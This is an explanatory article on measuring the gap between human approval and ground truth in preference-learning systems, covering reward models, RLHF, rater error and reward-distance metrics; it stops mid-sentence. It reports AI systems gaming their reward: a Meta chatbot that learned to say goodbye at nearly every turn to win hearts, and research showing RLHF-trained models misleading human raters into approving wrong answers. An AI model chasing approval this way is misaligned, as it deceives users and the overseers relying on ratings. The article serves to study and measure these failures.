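# How to measure the gap between aggregated human approval and ground truth in deployed preference-learning systems

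## Approval signals, reward models and the objective they stand in for

Preference learning trains or ranks a system by what people like instead of by a written specification of what it should do. Chatbot developers use it because almost anyone can choose between two answers, but nobody can fully define a good one. Recommender systems and public leaderboards of language models use the same approach.

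An *approval signal* is any expression of liking that a preference-learning system learns from, such as a vote between two answers, a thumbs-up, a rating or a click. A *rater* is anyone who gives one, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. The *reference objective* is what the system is supposed to achieve, such as correct answers or outcomes that users would endorse on reflection. It counts as ground truth where someone can establish it independently of approval. The *gap* is how far approval, or a score learned from approval, departs from the reference objective.

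### The signals that systems collect

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) list several formats in which raters can express approval: approve-or-disapprove votes, comparisons between two outputs, full or partial rankings, numerical ratings and free text. They want a format that people find natural, that carries information about their values, and that developers can train on. Free text does well on the first two criteria but was hard to train on when they wrote.

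Deployed products also record behaviour that users don't intend as a judgement. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, mention whether a user continues the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they come back the next day. Recommender systems have long used clicks, views and likes in the same way. Unlike paid annotators, who usually work from written guidelines, ordinary users follow none and may be reacting to almost anything.

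### One reaction, from the click to the policy

Han and colleagues describe the full process at Meta, where users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to attach a heart, the "Love" reaction. About one reply in a thousand receives one. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

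The team then assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, a reply, and a label showing whether the reply received a heart. They oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the set. On this data they trained a *reward model*, a model that predicts how much people will approve of an output. To build it, they took a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and replaced its output layer with one that gives the probability of a heart.

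The team then trained the *policy*, the system that writes the replies, here a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The policy produced four candidate replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for straying from its starting point. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the 0.3 version received 28% more, a rise from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%.

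The model also said goodbye more often after training. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to earn a heart, since people tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends. In the version with the heaviest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn. That version's average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28.

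Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the heart model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions that Meta observed. This shows that the model predicted user approval well, but not whether the replies were any better. Han and colleagues found that the same model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they explicitly say they do not claim to optimise "ground-truth user satisfaction".

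### Scores from comparisons

Hearts attach to single replies. In the more common arrangement a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, and the developer has to turn many such picks into a score for each answer. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

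$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of $y$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

To fit a reward model, developers typically take a language model, add an output that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to minimise

$$\sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

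over all recorded comparisons, where $y^+$ is the answer the rater chose and $y^-$ the one the rater rejected. A pair contributes 0.31 to the sum if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so the fit pushes chosen answers up and rejected ones down, most strongly where the model has the order wrong.

Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

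The formula also has no term for the rater's identity. If 30% of raters disagree with the rest on principle, the data look the same as if every rater made a mistake 30% of the time, and the standard fit treats both cases as noise around one shared scale. Developers justify using a single scale with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which requires preferences to be complete and transitive, among other conditions. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides, real preferences violate essentially all of these conditions because they change while people are labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic.

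### Optimising against the score

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, means training a policy to score higher on a reward model fitted to human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: training a language model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to collected preferences, and optimising the language model against that reward. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Lambert associates preference training mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, which is also where ground truth is hardest to obtain.

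The standard objective trades reward against distance from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over outputs the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, and it is zero if nothing has changed. $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward outputs. At the exact optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the total is one. A one-point lead in reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by 148 when $\beta$ is 5.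 This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

*Best-of-N sampling* applies the same pressure without training by drawing N outputs and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate its KL divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N, so KL divergence is suited to comparing runs of one method but can mislead across methods.

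### Three rewards

So far, "reward" has meant the number that training raises. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes that number from two other things people easily confuse with it.

- The oracle reward, $R^*$, is what the developers truly want, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, with no time limit.
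- The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what individual people give in practice, often under time pressure.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic stand-in for the human reward, usually a reward model.

For a computer program, $R^*$ might be whether it passes a full set of tests, $R^{\text{human}}$ a student's verdict after ten minutes, and $R^{\text{train}}$ whether it passes the two simplest tests. At Meta, $R^{\text{human}}$ was the heart reaction, and $R^{\text{train}}$ included the predicted probability of receiving one. $R^*$, which no instrument recorded, was whatever the company would have counted as a good reply.

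Each stand-in inherits the faults of what it copies. If rhetoric sways people's judgments, a reward model that imitates those judgments will score rhetoric highly. A policy that exploits the reward model may then gain human approval too, and Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. The gap lies between $R^*$ and either of the other two rewards, so a measurement has to specify which. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, add that nothing in the mathematics ties the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation together. Developers assume that a rising reward means an improving system, but this assumption can fail without any visible sign in training.

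### Five places where a gap can enter

A gap between the reference objective and the replies users see can open in five places. In an invented example, users ask a chatbot whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The chatbot has two possible replies, a confident, fluent yes, which is wrong, and a hedged no, which is right. Before training, it gives each half the time. The reference objective is correctness, so the share of wrong replies ought to be zero. With this even split and $\beta = 1$, the share of wrong replies after training equals the share of comparisons that the wrong reply wins, so one percentage can describe both throughout the example.

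**Raters misjudge answers.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferring fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Collecting more votes cancels raters' independent errors but not the errors they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction and that this bias can survive into the trained model, though this effect is proposed rather than measured. In the example, 60% of all users would pick the confident yes. Training on everyone's picks would raise the share of wrong replies from 50% to 60%, whereas the reference objective requires none.

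**The people who give feedback are unrepresentative.** Conitzer and colleagues ask how well a smaller group can represent everyone a system affects. At Meta, users chose whether to give feedback and did so on one reply in a thousand. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose most users who know the Great Wall story is a myth leave without voting, and 70% of those who do vote pick the yes. This self-selection adds 10 points.

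**The way conflicting preferences are combined can change the result**, even if every rater is sincere and the sample is perfect. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters and three options in which three established voting rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model amounts to choosing such a rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward, the model ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. This rule favours answers that are widely acceptable over answers that some people love and others reject. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it counterproductive to choose annotators for their different experiences of harm and then average those differences away.

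Many developers go further and replace the split on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting any model. In the example, this raises the yes share by 30 percentage points, from 70% to 100%.

**The reward model fits badly.** Lambert and Calandra report that reward models from 2022 agreed with held-out human choices at most 60–75% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among raters, which no model could predict, so accuracy alone does not measure bad fit. Meta's heart model, which captures factuality poorly, is a clearer example. But a bad fit doesn't always make things worse. Suppose the reward model was also trained on other questions where hedged answers won, and this affects its prediction for this one. It gives the yes a 90% chance of winning, and the share of wrong replies falls by 10 points.

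**Optimisation amplifies the remaining errors.** A reward can track quality well over ordinary outputs and still be wrong about the outputs it scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with three possible outputs. The worst appears only 2% of the time before training, so the reward correlates positively with quality overall. But that output has the highest reward, so hard optimisation shifts probability onto it. The goodbyes at Meta have the same structure, and Gao and colleagues traced how true quality first rises and then falls as optimisation pressure grows. In the Great Wall example, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 squares the odds of a yes, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, which raises the chatbot's error rate by 9 percentage points to 99%.

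The entries of +60, +10, +30, −10 and +9 points add up to 99 when counted from that zero, not from the chatbot's 50% before training. Each entry depends on the ones before it, so the five should not be read as independent causes with fixed sizes. If the developer had skipped the majority step and fitted the voters' 70% exactly, the same doubling of $\beta$ would have added more than 14 points instead of 9. The reward model's helpful error also offsets part of the damage from the earlier steps, so the total can be small even when individual faults are large.

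The parts add up only because every entry here is a difference in the same quantity, the share of wrong replies. Real studies seldom share a quantity. A study of raters may report how often they accept wrong answers, an evaluation of a reward model may report its accuracy on held-out choices, and a training run may report its reward in arbitrary units. Even two reward models for the same task do not share a scale. Gao and colleagues had to shift their models' scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and then rescale them, before they could compare the models.

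## Choosing a reference objective and obtaining labels for it

The tasks for which developers use preference learning seldom have known correct answers. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that true rewards exist for benchmark tasks such as games, where a program keeps the score, but generally not for practical uses of RLHF. The researchers' own judgement is an unreliable substitute. In one project that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, freelance labellers agreed with the researchers on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. But the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on the small subset they checked, so the labellers were not necessarily wrong on the 54% of summarisation items where they disagreed with the researchers.

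Anyone measuring the gap still has to pick a reference, and every candidate leaves something out.

### What can serve as a reference

A program can check some answers, such as the result of a calculation. For code, developers write *unit tests*, which run part of a program and compare its output with the expected one. Wen and colleagues used such tests to decide whether programs were correct. Tests take effort to write and are easy to rerun, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) mentions early evidence that AI agents often got the core function of a programming task right but left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work could pass a functional test and still be unfit to merge.

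Experts working without a time limit can judge qualities that nobody has written a test for. Code review is close to this kind of judgement. In the open-source projects that Becker and colleagues studied, a second developer typically read each change before the project accepted it, and the projects' standards covered more than whether the code ran. But each label takes a specialist's time, specialists disagree, and even a careful reviewer can't see what happens after the change goes live.

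A developer can write a specification of what counts as good, then have other people or a language model apply it to as many outputs as they like. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo label chatbot dialogues as helpful or not and harmless or not. This is cheap, but every omission and vague word in the specification affects the labels. Revel and colleagues also had to add a rule for pairs in which one reply was more helpful and the other less harmful.

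The verdict of an online community costs almost nothing to collect and captures the shared norms of whoever posts there. Researchers have, for example, compared a chatbot's advice on personal conflicts with a forum's majority view. A gold reward model, which Gao and colleagues used, replaces human labellers altogether. It can score millions of outputs, which makes it useful for studying how optimisation behaves, but it can't show whether people would want the result. Kaufmann and colleagues also see limits in synthetic feedback generally. They say it belongs in any test of an RLHF method but lacks the fatigue, distraction and inconsistency of real labellers.

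Finally, users can judge again, with more time or a better question. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. A question about value is closer to what an employer or a user cares about, and surveys cost little. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR suspects that respondents would have given lower figures if they had thought for longer. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

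### Measured outcomes: METR's trial with developers

A measured outcome replaces people's opinion of an effect with a record of what happened. The METR trial that Becker and colleagues describe is unusual because it collected both opinions and measured outcomes from the same people.

Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it, which stopped them from saving AI for the tasks that suited it. Because they had defined each task before the flip, AI couldn't change what counted as one task. They completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

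Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their completion time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased the measured time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' estimate after the trial therefore differed from the measured effect by 39 percentage points of completion time.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time those tasks took. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

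The reference also has weaknesses. Developers reported the time for each task themselves, with screen recordings as a partial check. The trial therefore compares one overall impression with the sum of many smaller reports, and errors in those reports would bias the result if they differed between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The simple ratio of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, while the 19% figure comes from a regression that corrects for the AI tasks having been slightly harder.

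Completion time also leaves out other things a developer might value. In Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, says that the trial measured only one aspect of productivity. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have liked it for a reason that completion time doesn't measure, though they were still wrong to believe that it saved them time.

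Collecting outcomes of this kind is expensive. The developers earned $150 an hour and spent about two hours on each task, so their pay alone came to roughly $300 per task, or $74,000 in total.

The result describes the tools of early 2025, used on large projects that the developers knew well, and should not be used as an estimate of the effect of current tools. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data unreliable. Pay had dropped to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had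 held back some tasks for the same reason, and those who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long tasks took.

The experiment probably underestimates the speed-up because participants held back the kind of task where they expected AI to help substantially. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis by TFD (2026), estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks of this kind, compared with 6% over all tasks. An experiment that takes a tool away from people gets harder to run as they come to like the tool more, so strong approval can itself make the reference less reliable.

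Many organisations ask their staff instead. In a review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, METR (2026) gave a staff survey little weight, partly because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers are hard to get. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a later METR investigation at the same company. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while benchmark scores implied that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because the first concerns one person's working speed and the second a whole company's progress.

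### How errors in the reference enter the result

Most studies treat their reference labels as correct. Suppose that raters answer a yes-or-no question wrongly at rate $a$, that the reference is wrong at rate $r$, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Rater and reference disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured disagreement is

$$d = a(1-r) + r(1-a).$$

If the raters' error rate $a$ is 20% and the reference's error rate $r$ is 10%, only the raters are wrong on 18% of items and only the reference is wrong on 8%, so the two disagree on 26%. Both are wrong on another 2%, which the study counts as correct.

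Treating the 26% disagreement rate as the raters' error rate overstates their error by six percentage points. It also makes improvements look smaller. If better instructions halve the raters' error from 20% to 10%, disagreement falls only from 26% to 18%. The overstatement is larger for more accurate raters. Raters who err on 2% of items would disagree with this reference on 11.6% of them.

If someone knows $r$ from an audit, the correction is simple:

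$$a = \frac{d-r}{1-2r}.$$

But it assumes that the raters' errors are independent of the reference's. If the raters make the same mistake on every item the reference gets wrong, disagreement drops to 10%, half the raters' true error of 20%. If their errors never overlap, disagreement rises to 30%. Without any assumption about the overlap, a disagreement of 26% and a reference error of 10% are consistent with a rater error anywhere from 16% to 36%.

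Revel and colleagues took recorded human choices as ground truth and found that an open-source reward model trained on those choices scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choices in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as the humans did both before and after training on these choices, but in only 34% of the pairs that it ranked the opposite way both times. Some of the reward model's apparent errors are therefore probably doubtful human labels. They could also be mistakes that the two language models share, and the models' agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

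An audit should recheck the items on which rater and reference disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disputed items misses every case in which both agree on a wrong label. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an informal check of the items that most divided the models, in which some published labels were hard to adjudicate.

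### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Determining which set of verdicts is at fault requires at least three sets and one strong assumption. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when the true answer is unavailable, with patient records as the intended application. Their *latent-class* model treats the truth as a hidden category that gives rise to the verdicts.

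A small case shows why this is possible. The disagreement formula is equivalent to

$$1-2d = (1-2a)(1-2r).$$

Take an expert who is wrong 10% of the time, an experienced rater who is wrong 20% of the time and a novice who is wrong 30% of the time, all independently. Expert and rater disagree on 26% of items, expert and novice on 34%, and rater and novice on 38%, so the values of $1-2d$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everything except the expert's error rate $e$:

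$$(1-2e)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

This gives $e = 10\%$, provided that the expert does better than chance. The calculation used nothing but the three rates of disagreement.

Real raters may err more in one direction, for instance by accepting wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Dawid and Skene's method therefore estimates $\theta_m(j \mid k)$, the probability that rater $m$ gives verdict $j$ when the truth is $k$. It alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out. Starting from provisional error rates, the first step computes how probable each answer is for item $i$:

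$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common answer $k$ is overall and $z_{im}$ is rater $m$'s verdict. The second step recalculates $\pi$ and every $\theta$ from those probabilities. The two steps repeat until the numbers settle. A reliable rater ends up counting for more than an unreliable one, whereas a majority vote weighs them equally.

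The multiplication in that formula is valid only if raters err independently once the truth is fixed. Suppose confident prose misleads both the rater and the novice, and the novice is also wrong on three-quarters of the items the rater gets wrong. Their error rates are still 20% and 30%, but they now disagree on only 20% of items instead of 38%. The same calculation then puts the expert's error at 25%, the novice's at 18% and the rater's at 3%, so the expert, who is the most accurate of the three, looks like the worst. If true answers divide evenly between yes and no, and errors are equally likely in both directions, these false estimates reproduce every pattern of votes exactly, so collecting more votes would never expose the mistake.

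Language models used as judges can share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them and found 51 items that all nine got wrong, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Knowing each judge's error rate doesn't solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three judges, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. Combining their labels as if their errors were independent gives the wrong label, even with the correct error rates.

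*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that if errors can depend on each other in any way, the votes can only narrow the answer to a range. To do better, researchers need outside knowledge of which raters tend to make the same mistakes. In medicine, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding this in advance from how the tests work, since two tests for the same biomarker are likely to fail together. For chatbot ratings, that would mean asking which raters respond to the same surface features, and checking some items with a method that ignores those features, such as a unit test.

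These problems don't make a single imperfect reference safer. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth did.

### Questions without a single right answer

Unlike the items discussed so far, much of what people ask chatbots has no true answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found substantive disagreement about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one collection of human comparisons and 24% in another. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, and more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. One prompt was about whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift. The two replies were 356 and 53 words long, and it is hard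 to see why preferring either one would be an error.

From cases like this, some conclude that there is no truth beyond what people like, and that approval is the objective. A study that takes this view can still measure whether the people who vote resemble the people who use the system, whether the same person gives the same answer twice, and whether the reward model reproduces the actual division of opinion. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models do not reproduce that division, favouring one reply about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. On this view, though, no vote can be called mistaken. This is a problem because factual and similar errors played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other.

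On the rival view, a preference can be mistaken by the person's own standards. If a third reply had simply recommended the gold necklace, someone might like it at first, then reject it on remembering that the recipient never wears gold. The reference is what the same person would choose with the relevant facts and enough time to think, and it can differ from person to person.

Reflective preference is difficult to use because someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how much thought is enough. In METR's survey, METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value from AI of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings and corrected their estimates, but it also considers it possible that they overcorrected. So information can change a judgement without clearly improving it. Time and experience alone may also do little. After finishing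 their tasks, the developers in the 2025 trial had lowered their estimate of the time AI saved only from 24% to 20%. Researchers who use reflective preference therefore have to fix the information and the waiting time before they see any results.

Suppose 100 people compare two replies and 60 choose the first. After reading a fact-check, 20 of those 60 switch to the second reply and 5 of the other 40 switch to the first, which leaves 45 in favour of the first. A reward model that predicts 60% has no gap if the objective is approval, but a gap of 15 percentage points if the objective is informed preference. The fact-check was also followed by changes in 25 of the 100 votes, more than the 15-point difference shows. Some of those 25 people might have switched anyway, so the study also needs a comparison group that votes twice and reads nothing in between.

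## Choosing a statistic for the gap

The fact-check example had two correct measurements of change among the same hundred people: a net shift of 15 percentage points and 25 changed votes. Any comparison of approval with a reference allows several such statistics. They can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, so the choice of statistic should depend on the decision it will inform.

### Approval against correctness

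Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, each either correct or wrong, and raters approve or reject every one.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Rejected | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Raters approved 60 of the 100 answers, and 60 of the 100 were correct, so the net gap is zero. They still misjudged 24 answers, an *error rate* of 24%. The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, is 12 out of 40, or 30%. Someone who reads only approved answers would care about the share of those that are wrong, which is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

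When a chatbot is usually right, raters can have a low error rate even if they rarely catch its mistakes. A rater who approves every answer from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time has an error rate of only 5%, but a false positive rate of 100%.

To check whether an update has raised approval faster than quality, a developer can subtract the gain in correctness from the gain in approval. Say the new version is again correct on 60 of 100 answers, but the same raters now approve 51 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen by 13 percentage points and correctness has not changed, so the difference is 13 points. The false positive rate has risen from 30% to 55%.

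A difference of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If $c$ is the share of correct answers, $h$ the share of those that raters approve, and $f$ the false positive rate, then the approval rate is

$$a = c\,h + (1-c)\,f.$$

With $h$ and $f$ fixed, a rise in $c$ raises approval by only $h-f$ times that amount. In the table $h$ is 80% and $f$ is 30%, so a 20-point rise in $c$ should raise approval by 10 points. If approval also rises by 20 points, the difference between the two gains is zero, even though half of the rise in approval came from something other than better answers. Wen and colleagues report the false positive rate alongside both gains.

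### Pairwise agreement, correlation and regret

Reward models give scores instead of verdicts, so they need other statistics. A proxy is any score used in place of the reference. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of response pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the reference. Guessing gives 50%. *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Regret* is the reference value lost by choosing the response the proxy ranks first instead of the best one available.

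Suppose ten responses to one prompt have true values of 1 through 10. Proxy A ranks the worst response first and the other nine in the right order, so it is wrong on the nine pairs that include the worst response. Proxy B ranks the best three correctly but reverses the order within the middle three and within the lowest four, so it is wrong on three pairs and six pairs respectively. Both proxies therefore agree with the truth on 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%, but picking the top-ranked response loses 9 points of true value under A and none under B.

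If each proxy's scores also run from 1 to 10, correlation does separate these two, at 0.45 for A and 0.83 for B. But it wrongly puts proxy C ahead of B. C only swaps the best two responses, so its correlation is 0.99, but picking its top-scored response loses 1 point, whereas picking B's loses nothing.

Regret depends on how many responses the proxy selects from. If someone draws a few of the ten responses at random and keeps the one the proxy ranks highest, the average loss compared with the best response drawn is as follows.

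| Responses drawn | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Proxy C is best for choosing among two or four responses, but proxy B is best for choosing among all ten. A regret figure therefore means little without the size of the pool.

Regret also demands more of the reference. An order is enough for pairwise agreement, while regret needs values whose differences mean something, such as tests passed or minutes saved. (Distortion, a related measure for methods of combining many people's preferences, is a worst-case ratio of average utilities instead of a difference.)

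### Why raw reward scores cannot be subtracted

Subtracting a reward model's score from the reference value does not measure the gap, because the comparisons used to fit the model determine its scores only up to an added constant, which can differ from one prompt to the next. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, and in the version that *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses, both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two poems written for one prompt at 6 and 5, and two answers to a tax question at 1 and 0. Adding 10 to both tax scores would fit the comparisons equally well, so the scores are not evidence that the chatbot is better at poems than at tax. The constants cancel in the difference between two policies' average rewards if both policies answer the same prompts. Otherwise, the difference may come entirely from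 the constants.

Revel and colleagues allowed for this by giving each prompt its own constant in their regression, which estimates how many points their reward model adds for features such as harmlessness.

The unit is also a problem, because a one-point lead always corresponds to the same chance of winning a comparison. It therefore measures how consistently raters prefer a response, not how much better the response is. If 99% of raters pick the reply without a spelling mistake, it leads by 4.6 points, but if 60% pick the reply with the correct dose of a medicine, it leads by only 0.4. Subtracting these leads from a measure of harm to patients would not give a meaningful gap.

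Even two rewards in the same unit can have very different values and still rank policies identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive number changes every score but no preference between policies. Conversely, a reward close to zero and its negative are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

### Distances that ignore shift and scale

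Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes these irrelevant differences before comparing two rewards. They had in mind systems that act over many steps. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ there belongs to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. In such systems a designer can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back when the system leaves, which changes the reward at each step but not which policy is best. EPIC first removes bonuses of this kind by replacing $R$ with

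$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),\,C(R_2)\big)}{2}}.$$

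The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the prompt is the state and the reply is the action. Nothing follows the reply, so $\gamma$ is zero and the first formula reduces to the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting the average removes the unknown constant for each prompt, and the correlation then removes the scale. With equal weight on all ten responses, the distances from the truth in the earlier example are 0.52 for proxy A, 0.29 for B and 0.08 for C.

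Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. The loss from using the policy that is optimal for one reward, judged by the other reward, is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the reward doing the judging, and $K$ reflects how much more often the optimal policies make a given transition than the coverage distribution contains it. The limit goes to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. For proxy C it comes to about 36 points, although no choice among the ten responses can cost more than 9.

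The measured gap also depends on which behavior the test data covers. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task to make their own method, EPIC, fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's movements and 0.017 on random movements. Yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, against −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. The distance was large, at 0.397, only when measured on a mixture of expert and random movements. Testing a reward model only on a chatbot's ordinary replies can miss the same kind of fault.

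STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, comes with a stronger guarantee. It also starts by removing differences that can't affect how policies rank, then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under the reference and under the proxy. If the proxy rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then the loss from switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ satisfies

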